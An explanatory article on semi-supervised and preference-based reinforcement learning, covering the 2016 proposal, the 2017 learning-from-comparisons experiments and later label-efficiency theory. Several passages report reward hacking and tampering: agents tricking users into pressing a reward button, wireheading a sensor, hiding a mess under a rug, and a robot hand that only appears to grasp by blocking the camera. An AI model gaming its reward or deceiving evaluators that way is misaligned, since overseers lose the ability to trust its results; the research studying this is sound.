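# Training agents with few reward labels: preference-based reinforcement learning and the 2016 semi-supervised proposal

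## What was proposed in 2016 and what would count as success

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a real office. At every step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, a number that rates the current state. *Part 1* of OpenAI's online course on the subject calls the rule that picks the agent's actions its policy, a single run through the environment an episode, and the sum of the rewards in an episode the return. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

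Semi-supervised reinforcement learning is the problem of training an agent that sees its reward on only a small share of episodes or timesteps, while its performance still counts on all of them. Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that a reward is readily available at every step, as in an Atari game, where the score provides it. When the reward is a person's opinion, someone has to look at what the agent did and judge how good it was, and an agent may need many thousands of episodes. Two texts from 2016 presented semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a problem in AI safety. Its main practical test since then has been preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a teacher says which of two short clips of behaviour is better and the agent trains on a reward learned from those answers.

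### A robot whose work takes hours to judge

The running example, a fictional robot that cleans an office, comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of ways in which machine learning systems might cause accidents. Ideally, the robot's reward would be something like the judgment of a user who has spent a few hours inspecting the result. The robot should throw out stray candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones. The surest way to check this is to ask people whether they have lost anything, but nobody will do that after every sweep of the floor. In practice, the designers therefore train on signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether the user looks happy or whether any dirt is visible. These signals match the real objective only roughly, and a robot that optimises them hard may find ways to score well without meeting that objective.

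Careful inspection takes too long to replace the easily obtained signals in every episode. If one inspection takes two hours and the robot needs 10,000 episodes, inspecting them all would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's full-time work. Inspecting one episode in a hundred would take 200 hours, which a small team could manage. Amodei and colleagues classify this difficulty as a problem of "scalable oversight", and semi-supervised reinforcement learning is the framework they discuss at most length.

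The 2016 proposal came largely from Paul Christiano, one of its co-authors, who had published an informal essay on the idea on 6 May 2016. Christiano divides training into two kinds of episode. In a labelled episode, the agent sees its reward as usual. In an unlabelled episode, it acts and observes what happens but never sees its reward, though the reward still exists. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025), which studies a more recent formal version of the problem, gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops receiving rewards, but the task has not changed, and the supervisor would have given the same rewards if present.

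The agent can receive reward labels in two ways. Under random labelling, each episode has a fixed chance of being labelled. Under active labelling, the agent requests the reward on the episodes or timesteps where it would learn most, and tries to keep both the number of requests and the total training time low. In either case, the obvious baseline is to discard the unlabelled episodes and run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the rest, which works but is very slow. The research problem is to learn from the unlabelled episodes too.

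The term "semi-supervised reinforcement learning" has a second meaning, which can cause confusion. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses it for problems where the reward function is available in some settings but not others, and the policy has to succeed in both kinds. This work is about transferring a skill to new settings, and it offers little guidance on how to use a limited supply of human judgments within one setting.

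### The price of a label

Christiano suggested scoring an algorithm by N + 1000F, where N is the total number of episodes it needs to learn the task and F is the number on which it gets feedback. Lower scores are better, and one label adds as much to the score as a thousand episodes of practice. For a task that takes 10,000 episodes when every one is labeled, the formula gives the following results.

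| Training run | N | F | N + 1000F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode labelled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,010,000 |
| 1% labelled, learning just as fast | 10,000 | 100 | 110,000 |
| 1% labelled, learning ten times slower | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 1% labelled, unlabelled episodes ignored | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 11,000,000 |

Full labelling costs 91 times as much as the ideal case in the second row. If scarce labels make learning ten times slower, and labels keep arriving at the same 1% rate, it costs only about nine times as much. At a slowdown of 91, the two cost the same. The last row is the baseline, assuming it needs the same 10,000 labelled episodes and must run a million episodes to collect them. It costs more than labelling everything. Under this measure, a low labelling rate therefore saves nothing by itself, and any saving has to come from the unlabelled episodes or from a better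 choice of what to label.

Slower learning hurts the score less if the agent needs more practice but not more labels. An agent that needs ten times the practice but still only 100 labels in total scores 200,000, about 50 times better than full labelling, because practice without labels adds little to the score. With ten labels the score is 20,000, half of it from practice, so using even fewer labels could at most halve it.

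The factor of 1000 is a convention, and the measured benefit depends heavily on it. If a label took only as many resources as ten episodes, as it might when a judgment takes seconds and the environment is a slow physical robot, the 1% regime would reduce total resource use by at most a factor of ten, and a tenfold slowdown would cancel that saving. The measure also doesn't account for the quality of the judgments or what the agent does when unobserved.

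*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first shown at a workshop in 2016, studies a closely related problem. The agent decides at each step whether to see its reward, and tries to maximise total reward minus a fixed query cost c for each reward it sees. The simplest case is a bandit, a problem with a handful of options, or arms, each with an unknown average reward. Regret here means the reward lost by not always choosing the best arm, plus the total query cost. Worst-case regret over n rounds grows as n to the power 1/2 in an ordinary bandit, and as n to the power 2/3 when there is a query cost. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 against 10,000. Even in this simple setting, a better algorithm cannot close the gap entirely, because telling two nearly equal arms apart takes many observations. In an ordinary bandit those observations add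 little regret, since the arms give nearly the same reward, but here each one adds c.

### Cheap signals as evidence

The proposal has two motivations, saving labour and a safety argument, and the safety argument is the more contestable.

Christiano's example is a reward button that the user presses when the agent has done well. A conventional agent tries to maximise presses, so it can succeed by tricking the user into pressing the button or by taking the button and pressing it directly. In the semi-supervised design, the reward is the outcome of a laborious examination that happens only occasionally, and a press is evidence of how that examination would turn out. Deceiving the user gains the agent nothing and loses it information, because the press no longer predicts the outcome. Amodei and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a robot that sweeps a mess under the rug. The user's pleased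 reaction stops corresponding to the real reward, so the robot has reason to avoid the trick. They also suggest that such an agent may have an incentive to be transparent, since it benefits from as much honest, easily obtained feedback as it can get.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, showed in the same month as Christiano's essay that an agent may tamper with its own reward sensor even if it treats the reward only as evidence. They call this tampering wireheading. A chess program, for example, might make the sensor report a win whatever is on the board. They define an agent that uses the reward r only to infer an unknown utility function u, and that chooses actions for their expected utility. If the agent sees r in state s, it rules out every utility function except those with u(s) = r, so its estimate of the utility of s is exactly r.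 Averaged over all possible outcomes, the value it places on an action is therefore the expected reward, as for an ordinary agent, and it tampers just as readily. To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow the agent to take an action only if, in each state the action might lead to, the probability it gives to observing each reward equals the probability it gives to that reward being the state's true utility. A rigged sensor fails this condition because the agent is sure it will see a win but unsure whether it will really have won.

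Christiano's design has a second source of information, which Everitt and Hutter's agent lacks. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines how much such a source helps. In its model, every state has a true reward, but a corruption function may alter it before the agent sees it. For example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. Even if only a few states are corrupt and the environment is otherwise easy, an agent that treats observed rewards purely as evidence can lose, on average per step, a share 1 − 1/n of the available reward, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With a hundred such states, that is 99%. The loss arises because the agent learns about the shower only while standing in it, so nothing contradicts the false reading.

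An occasional careful evaluation can break that circle, because a supervisor can judge one state while the robot is in another. For example, the robot can ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is good. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward of every state in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from at least one state known to be safe, such as the laboratory, or from more than 2q different states, where q is the largest number of states that may be corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote gives the true reward. They conclude that semi-supervised reinforcement learning can meet the first condition under fairly realistic assumptions, and that ordinary reinforcement learning can meet neither if there is any corruption.

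The theorem supports Christiano's argument, but it covers only faults that depend on where the agent is when it receives the evaluation. It doesn't apply if the supervisor is wrong about the shower even in the laboratory, and Everitt and colleagues say such mistakes probably need different assumptions. Similarly, it applies to a mess hidden under the rug only if the careful inspection includes looking there.

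*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) later applied the separation between acting and being judged in practical algorithms. The agent asks for feedback on an action drawn independently of the one it takes. If the action it takes tampers with the feedback, the inflated score goes to the action it asked about, so training does not systematically reinforce tampering.

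### The algorithms and the ladder of experiments

Amodei and colleagues list four approaches. The most direct is supervised reward learning, which uses the labelled episodes to train a model that predicts the reward from the state. This is called a reward model, and it estimates the missing rewards in other episodes, with less weight given to uncertain estimates. The best-known later version of this approach is the 2017 method of learning from comparisons between clips. A second approach adds semi-supervised or active learning. For instance, the agent might identify striking events and ask for the rewards attached to them. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, a note on the same theme, describes both additions as standard research problems in machine learning, which is part of their appeal.

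The remaining two approaches use the unlabelled episodes for something other than reward. Many algorithms estimate V(s), the expected return from state s onward, and improve the estimate with the Bellman equation, V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. An unlabelled step lacks r but still shows which s′ followed s. Amodei and colleagues suggest using these observed transitions to make the updates more accurate or, for agents that plan ahead, to improve their model of how the environment responds to actions. Krueger and colleagues also noticed that an agent can learn how its environment works without querying rewards, and that it sometimes does best to learn this first so that it can choose better queries afterwards.

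Amodei and colleagues proposed starting with very simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes. They expected success there, understandably, because the reward is easy to learn. In Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the standard current version, the agent earns 1 point per step until the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart runs off the edge or the episode reaches 500 steps, so the return is the length of the episode. An agent that has learned this from a few labelled episodes can score all the others itself.

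The next step is Atari games. An agent might learn to play from a few direct reward signals while relying on the score shown on the screen, or, with the score blanked out, from a few well-chosen questions about how many points it got when a particular enemy ship blew up. Amodei and colleagues also describe harder variants, in which the agent can change the displayed score without changing the real one, or has to pause the game to see it. The final step is tasks with much more complex rewards, preferably in the physical world, such as robot locomotion or industrial control, where a person could supply the rewards directly if learning were efficient enough.

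### Four tests

Taken together, the two texts commit the proposal to four claims that experiments can check.

1. Near-full performance from few labels. The agent should learn almost as quickly and as reliably as one that sees every reward. The right comparison is with an agent trained on the true reward, and a result that merely beats other label-starved methods does not settle it.

2. Real gains from unlabelled data. Here the comparison is with the baseline that has the same labels and ignores everything else. The gain is far from automatic. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TraPO*, trained a language model on mathematics questions, some with known answers and some without, and rewarded it on the latter according to signs of its own confidence. Adding 3,000 unlabelled questions to 1,000 labelled ones in the plain way raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. When they kept only those unlabelled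 questions on which the model's progress over training resembled its progress on labelled ones, the gain was 3.2 points. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled questions the same method beat a model trained on 45,000 labelled ones, which is the strongest showing so far for the original idea outside games and robots.

3. Gains from choosing questions. An agent that picks what to ask should do better than one that gets the same number of labels at random. The intuition, as *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) has it, is that a person need not supply a reward the agent can already predict. Putting a number on a question is harder. Krueger and colleagues point out that one more observation seldom changes which option looks best, so an agent that values questions one at a time will rate them near zero and stop asking too soon.

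4. Resistance to manipulable proxies. Given a cheap signal that it is able to inflate, like the displayed score in the altered Atari game, the agent should go on doing well by the true reward. This is the claim that makes the proposal a matter of safety as well as economy. Preference-based methods face it in an awkward form, because the reward model they train on is itself a cheap proxy, fitted to a few judgments, and the agent spends its whole training pushing that model's output as high as it will go.

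## Learning a reward function from comparisons of short clips

The 2016 idea got its first large practical test in June 2017. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without ever showing them a reward. Contractors provided most of the feedback by comparing clips one to two seconds long. OpenAI and DeepMind collaborated on the work, and two of its authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had also worked on the 2016 proposal. Training on comparisons has since become a standard way to tune language models, under the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls preference data the engine of that process.

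### The training loop

The method trains two neural networks side by side, the policy and the reward model. The reward model takes an observation and an action and returns a number. Three processes run in parallel:

1. The agent acts in the environment. The reward model supplies a reward for each step, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum.
2. A program cuts short clips out of the agent's recent behaviour and shows them in pairs to a teacher. The teacher can choose the left clip or the right one, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the program drops the pair.
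3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the answers collected so far.

The agent immediately trains on each new version of the reward model. This changes its behaviour, so the next clips contain situations that no earlier clip did. OpenAI's released code for running this loop, RL-Teacher, is fewer than 1,000 lines of Python, excluding the agents.

The agent moves at random at first, so people begin by judging which of two random clips is less bad. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of all comparisons at this stage in the robotics tasks, and 500 in each Atari game. They then asked for comparisons less often. In Atari, the rate after T frames was roughly proportional to 5,000,000/(T + 5,000,000), so it had halved after 5 million frames and fallen to a tenth after 45 million. The schedule balances the need for a usable reward model early, without which the agent may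 settle into bad habits, against the need for new comparisons as the agent improves.

The reward model keeps changing while the agent trains, so Christiano and colleagues used policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to raise the expected return and had worked well with changing rewards before. They used the algorithms A2C for Atari and TRPO for the robots, with settings already known to work in ordinary reinforcement learning. They changed only TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for unpredictable actions, which keeps the agent exploring.

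"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" removed hints about the task from its environments. If an episode ends whenever the robot falls over, the agent can infer that falling matters even when it sees no reward. The paper therefore replaced these early endings with a penalty, which the agent had to learn like any other part of the reward. In the Atari games, it covered the score with a black rectangle. This makes the test cleaner, but it also means that these experiments cannot show whether an agent would tamper with a displayed score.

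The 2017 method is the supervised reward learning algorithm from the 2016 list, with some active learning added. Several reward models predict which clip in each candidate pair the teacher will prefer, and the teacher compares the pairs on which the predictions differ most. The method leaves out the 2016 suggestion to give uncertain estimates less weight, so the agent trains on every predicted reward as if it were real. The agent also doesn't learn a model of its environment. Unlabelled behaviour is used only to train the policy, which learns from a predicted reward at every step, while the reward model learns only from clips that a teacher has compared.

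Even that use of unlabelled behaviour was a large step. In earlier systems by James MacGlashan, Patrick Pilarski and their colleagues, the agent learned only during episodes in which a person gave feedback, which is essentially the 2016 baseline. Christiano and colleagues considered this infeasible for Atari games, where learning a good policy takes thousands of hours of experience.

### From answers to rewards

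Nobody ever supplies a correct reward, so the reward model has no target to fit directly. The solution is to treat it as a predictor of the teacher's answers. For a clip A, add up the predicted rewards of all its steps and call the total R(A). The probability that the teacher prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to estimate scores from pairwise comparisons. The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. Equal totals give 0.5, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings determines the predicted probability that one beats the other.

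Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −[m(A) ln P(A over B) + m(B) ln P(B over A)].

Here m(A) and m(B) record the teacher's answer. The preferred clip gets 1 and the other gets 0, or each gets a half for a tie.

Suppose the predicted totals are 2 for clip A and 1 for clip B. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is e²/(e² + e) = 0.731. If the teacher does prefer A, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. Training then raises the predicted rewards in A and lowers those in B, in proportion to the predicted probability of the teacher preferring B, 1 − 0.731 = 0.269. A comparison that the model already predicts correctly with near certainty therefore changes the predicted rewards very little.

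The formula assumes that the teacher is unreliable when two clips are nearly equal but almost never wrong when they are far apart. People also make some mistakes at a steady rate, however obvious the answer is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the teacher answers at random. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with nearly the same reward model, gives this correction as 0.9P + 0.05. In the example, it lowers the probability from 0.731 to 0.708. The table gives the loss for each possible answer.

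| Teacher's answer | Loss without the correction | Loss with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.313 | 0.345 |
| Tie | 0.813 | 0.788 |
| B is better | 1.313 | 1.231 |

The correction makes little difference here, but it matters when the predicted totals are far apart. With totals of 10 and 0, an answer in favour of the second clip gives a loss of 10 without the correction and about 3 with it, so one careless answer can have much less effect on training.

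A single answer applies to a whole clip and doesn't show which step earned it. Only many comparisons together provide that information. If the agent loses the ball in many of the clips the teacher rejects, the simplest way for the network to fit the answers is to give losing the ball a low reward. The formula also adds up rewards without discounting, which assumes that the teacher doesn't care when in the clip something happens.

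A reward model can fit the comparison labels poorly and still train a good agent. Ibarz and colleagues mostly used a scripted teacher, a program that answers comparisons using the game's hidden score. In the driving game Enduro, the reward model's loss was more than four times the lowest possible value. Points in Enduro accumulate continuously with speed, so the scripted teacher often chose between two nearly identical clips based on a one-point difference. The reward model failed to predict most of those choices but learned to recognize important events, such as crashes. Its predictions correlated closely with the score, and the agent played well.

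### Small datasets and arbitrary scales

A few hundred or a few thousand answers are few enough for a neural network to memorise, and a reward model that did so would be useless on new behaviour. Christiano and colleagues therefore held out a fraction 1/e of the comparisons (about 37%) to check the fit, which leaves roughly 440 out of 700 for training. They also penalised large network weights, and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They raised the penalty when the ratio was above this range, which suggests memorisation, and lowered it when the ratio was below, which means the network can fit the training comparisons more closely.

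The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. The method normalises each network's predictions separately, then averages them to produce the reward. Averaging reduces the effect of any one network's errors, and disagreement between the networks helps determine which clips to ask people to compare. The ensemble is probably not essential, at least in Atari. Ibarz and colleagues used a single network because choosing questions by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random, and the ensemble slowed down the updates.

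Normalisation is necessary because comparisons leave the reward partly undetermined. Both clips in a pair have the same length, so adding 5 to the reward at every step changes both totals equally and leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The scale of the reward is also a by-product of the fitting, and deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to it. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and gave them a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Being unable to determine the added constant could do real harm in a task whose episodes can end early, since a positive reward at every step favours staying alive and a negative one favours ending quickly. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings to avoid giving hints, which also removed this problem.

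### Why comparisons, and why clips

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score them, mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robotics tasks. A score out of 100 for each clip would carry far more information than a comparison, but only if a 60 meant the same thing each time.

They also tested how much the information lost in comparisons matters when scores are consistent. In one ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces a single component, a scripted teacher reported the true total reward of each clip, and the reward model fitted those totals by minimising the squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because rewards there vary widely in size. A 10% error on a clip with a total reward of 1,000 adds 10,000 to the squared error, while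 a 10% error on a clip with a total of 10 adds only 1, so a few extreme clips dominate the fit. With comparisons, the reward model only has to get the order right. In Atari, they limited rewards to between −1 and 1, which left little more than the sign to predict. Scores and comparisons gave noticeably different results there, but neither was consistently better.

Comparisons work less well when the size of a reward matters. Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparing rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same answer as comparing 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if it happens to get other pairs that link these rewards through intermediate ones. In the submarine game Seaquest, their reward model did not learn how much more the game awards for bringing a full load of divers to the surface than for shooting enemies.

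Christiano and colleagues found that single frames were a poor substitute for clips on the robotics tasks. Cutting the clips to one step changed performance a great deal, and they estimated that matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. They did not run this test in Atari, where the reward model takes four consecutive frames as input. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame.

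The best clip length therefore depends on how long the teacher takes to judge a clip. People needed some time to work out what a very short clip showed, so shortening it further saved almost no time. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which this was true, which was 1.5 seconds for the robots and about 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps, in Atari. Riad Akrour and colleagues had earlier asked people to compare entire runs. By using clips in their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

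### Results on simulated robots

The first experiments used eight control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, including a one-legged hopper, a four-legged "ant", an arm that reaches for a target and a simple pole-balancing task. Christiano and colleagues trained an agent on each task with 700 human comparisons. These agents never saw the benchmark's true reward, which served only to measure their performance. For reference, the researchers trained other agents with 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons from a scripted teacher, and others directly on the true reward.

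With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary training on all eight tasks, although their progress was less stable and varied more between runs. At three to five seconds per answer, 700 comparisons take between 35 minutes and an hour. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on the ant task, where they did clearly better. This was apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. However, each human result comes from a single run, while the others are averages of five, and one of the authors supplied the human answers for two tasks.

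With 1,400 scripted comparisons, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. This is surprising because the scripted comparisons were based only on that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model also rewards behaviour that usually comes just before a reward, so the agent gets useful guidance sooner. In the conference version, they add that the difference may instead come from the scale of the rewards or from the entropy bonus, so the result is weak evidence that learned rewards are better than the originals.

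On these tasks, the method achieves near-full performance from few labels, which passes the first of the four tests. But the tasks are fairly easy. Their true rewards are at most quadratic functions of positions, distances and speeds, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler reward model would have been enough.

### Results in Atari games

Atari was harder because the reward model had to work from pixels. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games. For the scripted teacher, the paper repeats the robotics counts of 350, 700 and 1,400. This must be a slip, because the same passage then discusses results from 3,300 scripted comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues list the 2017 scores under 3,300 and 5,500 comparisons.

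With only 3,300 scripted comparisons, agents matched or came close to ordinary training on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents eventually got near that level but learned more slowly. They never reached it on Breakout and Space Invaders, although they improved a good deal and often cleared the first level of Space Invaders.

Human answers usually worked as well as the same number of scripted ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted ones. They clearly failed on Qbert, where the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In Enduro, however, the agent trained on human answers beat the one trained on the true reward. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so ordinary training with the same algorithm struggled, as did training on scripted answers, but people tended to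 reward any progress towards overtaking.

The Enduro result also shows that the baseline can be weak. Ibarz and colleagues repeated the experiment on six of the games with a different learning algorithm, DQN, which estimates the value of each action. The table compares their scores with those from 2017. All the runs used scripted comparisons and no human demonstrations.

| Game | 2017 method, 3,300 comparisons | 2017 method, 5,500 comparisons | DQN, 3,400 comparisons | DQN, 6,800 comparisons |
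|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

In the 2017 runs, adding 2,200 comparisons made a big difference in Qbert, some difference in Seaquest and none in the other four games. Changing the learning algorithm raised the Enduro score from 0 to at least 1,400 and cut the BeamRider score by more than half. Scores vary between runs, especially in Breakout. Ibarz and colleagues also chose their questions at random, so the two halves of the table differ in more than the algorithm. Still, some of the shortfall in Atari comes from how well the agent learns and explores once it has a reward, not from a shortage of labels.

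### How little feedback this was

Across all the experiments, human feedback took between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task and covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. In Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of a 50-million-step run. At 15 steps per second, the clips would last about 5 hours and the whole run about 926 hours. Christiano and colleagues give a lower overall figure, about 0.1%, in the abstract in the conference proceedings.

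The second test needs a comparison with the baseline that ignores unlabelled behaviour, which these numbers don't provide. Ibarz and colleagues make the same point about their own results, noting that a fair comparison would be with an agent that sees the true reward on only 1% of its training steps. They say such an agent would do very poorly, which seems likely, but they report no figures for it.

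Christiano and colleagues calculated that training an Atari agent for a day on a rented machine cost about $25, and that five hours of labelling, enough for about 5,000 comparisons, cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Free labels would have reduced the total only from $61 to $25, so they concluded that further savings on feedback were already bringing diminishing returns. That conclusion depends on each judgment taking seconds. If each one required a two-hour inspection, as in the 2016 cleaning robot example, 5,000 labels would take 10,000 hours, and computing would be a tiny share of the cost.

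### Goals that have no score

Benchmarks with a hidden score let researchers measure how well the method works, but it is meant for tasks that have no score. The best-known example is a backflip by the one-legged hopper. One author answered about 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper, reports about 70 hours of simulated practice. The 900 pairs of clips show at most 45 minutes of that practice, or about 1%.

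For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. It multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depended on height and a few other quantities. The robot flipped, but much less elegantly. The backflip is a fair example of a goal that is easy to recognise but hard to write down, although this was a single task and judging elegance from a video is subjective.

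Christiano and colleagues also used 800 comparisons to train a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, they trained an agent in Enduro to drive level with other cars instead of overtaking them, although changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

In all of these cases the teacher judged clips at a glance, without the laborious examination in the 2016 proposal, and could judge only what was visible on the screen. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

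A similar problem appeared when OpenAI applied human feedback to text. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes language models trained on people's judgments, with 60,000 labels for summarisation. The researchers had asked the labellers only to make sure the summaries were accurate. The labellers came to prefer sentences copied whole from the original, and the models learned to copy.

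## How many labels theory says an agent needs

The simulated robots of 2017 each learned from 700 human comparisons. Leaving ties aside, the answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information, so 700 answers carry at most 88 bytes, about the length of a short sentence. The 5,500 comparisons used to train an Atari agent carry less than 700 bytes.

A series of n two-way answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ reward functions, which sets a lower bound on the number of labels an agent needs. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of ten features of the situation, and each weight takes one of 16 values. There are 16¹⁰ = 2⁴⁰ such rewards, so no method can always identify the right one with fewer than 40 answers. The number of states in the world does not affect this bound unless the reward has no structure. If each of a million states may be good or bad independently of the rest, the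 lower bound is a million answers. The number of labels needed should therefore depend on the complexity of the reward rather than that of the world, as long as the reward is simpler.

Unreliable answers raise the minimum number of labels an agent needs. If a teacher answers correctly with probability ½ + Δ, standard information theory gives an upper limit on the information in one answer.

| Chance of a correct answer | Δ | Bits per answer, at most | Answers per bit, at least |
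|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.3 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.029 | 34 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 0.0012 | 870 |

For small Δ the last column grows as 1/Δ², and that factor comes back in nearly every result below.

A lower bound on the number of labels does not show that any algorithm gets near it. In reinforcement learning, unlike in ordinary active learning, the agent may also not yet know how to reach the situations it would be most useful to ask about.

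### Explore first, then ask

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, get round this obstacle by separating exploration from questions. Their teacher does not compare clips. The teacher looks at one action in one state and calls it good or bad. The algorithm has three stages:

1. The agent explores with no reward at all. It gives itself a bonus for trying actions it has seldom tried, and it stores every state and action it visits along with what happened next.
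2. The algorithm draws up a list of questions from this store. At each point it considers all the reward functions that still roughly agree with one another on the questions already listed, finds the stored situation where two of them disagree most, and adds it to the list. The teacher then answers the whole list.
3. The agent plans a policy from the stored transitions and the learned reward, without acting again.

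The uncertainty about a situation z is the largest value of |f(z) − f′(z)| over all pairs of functions f and f′ in the class whose squared differences on the listed questions sum to at most β², where β is a tolerance set in advance. This uncertainty doesn't depend on the answers, so the teacher can answer all the questions in one batch. The algorithm then fits a function to the answers by least squares and calls an action good if the fitted probability of the answer "good" is above one half.

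Kong and Yang prove that with high probability this yields a policy within ε of the best possible return, for any ε, after a number of questions of order

H · dim² / Δ²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode, which appears because each step may have its own reward function. The quantity dim measures the complexity of the class of functions that the algorithm searches. Δ is the teacher's margin, as in the table above.

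The theorem assumes realisability, meaning that the class contains the function that describes the teacher's answers. It also assumes a margin. For every state and action, the teacher's chance of answering "good" must differ from one half by more than Δ, on the correct side. The teacher may make random mistakes but must be right more often than wrong in each case. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object would break this condition, and asking the teacher again would not help. The theorem further assumes a binary reward, which Kong and Yang extend to a fixed number of evenly spaced levels. Finally, the world must be either small enough to tabulate or linear in a set of known, non-negative features.

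The last assumption is that the class has a bounded eluder dimension. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes this informally as the longest sequence of adversarially chosen points one must see before the function's value is predictable everywhere else. Take a reward of the form w₁ × speed + w₂ × tilt, with unknown weights. One observation at speed 1 and tilt 0 gives w₁, and another at speed 0 and tilt 1 gives w₂. The reward is then predictable in every situation, so no sequence can contain more than two situations whose rewards are unpredictable from the earlier ones. The formal definition allows for error. A situation is independent of the earlier ones if two functions in the class can nearly agree on all the earlier ones and still differ noticeably on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every situation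 is independent of those before it. For linear functions of d features, both the eluder dimension and dim are about d, up to logarithmic factors.

A simple class can nevertheless have a large eluder dimension. Suppose a teacher approves of every speed above some unknown threshold, and there are 1,000 possible speeds. Ten reliable answers are enough, as the counting argument suggests, if the agent always asks about the middle of the remaining range. But the eluder dimension is 1,000, because an agent that starts at the lowest speed and works upwards, hearing "bad" each time, still cannot predict the next answer. Part of the gap between ten and 1,000 comes from asking all the questions in one batch, since the agent must then include every speed to distinguish all neighbouring thresholds.

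### Where the world and the accuracy went

The number of questions does not grow with the complexity of the environment's transitions because the teacher is asked only about the reward. The agent learns the transitions from unlabelled episodes, as the 2016 proposal hoped. It may need many of them. With S states and A actions, Kong and Yang's bound on the number of episodes is of order H⁴SA/ε², plus a term that grows with S² but only with 1/ε. The agent can reuse the same exploration for a new task, but it has to ask a new set of questions. Ordinary algorithms consult the reward at every step, and the number of labels they need grows as 1/ε² and depends on the complexity of the reward or of the transitions, whichever is greater.

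The number of labels needed does not depend on the target accuracy either, but for a different and more fragile reason. The reward is binary, so rounding removes small errors. Once the remaining uncertainty is smaller than the margin everywhere in the store, the learned reward is exactly right there, and more labels would not improve it. A more accurate policy then requires more exploration but no more labels.

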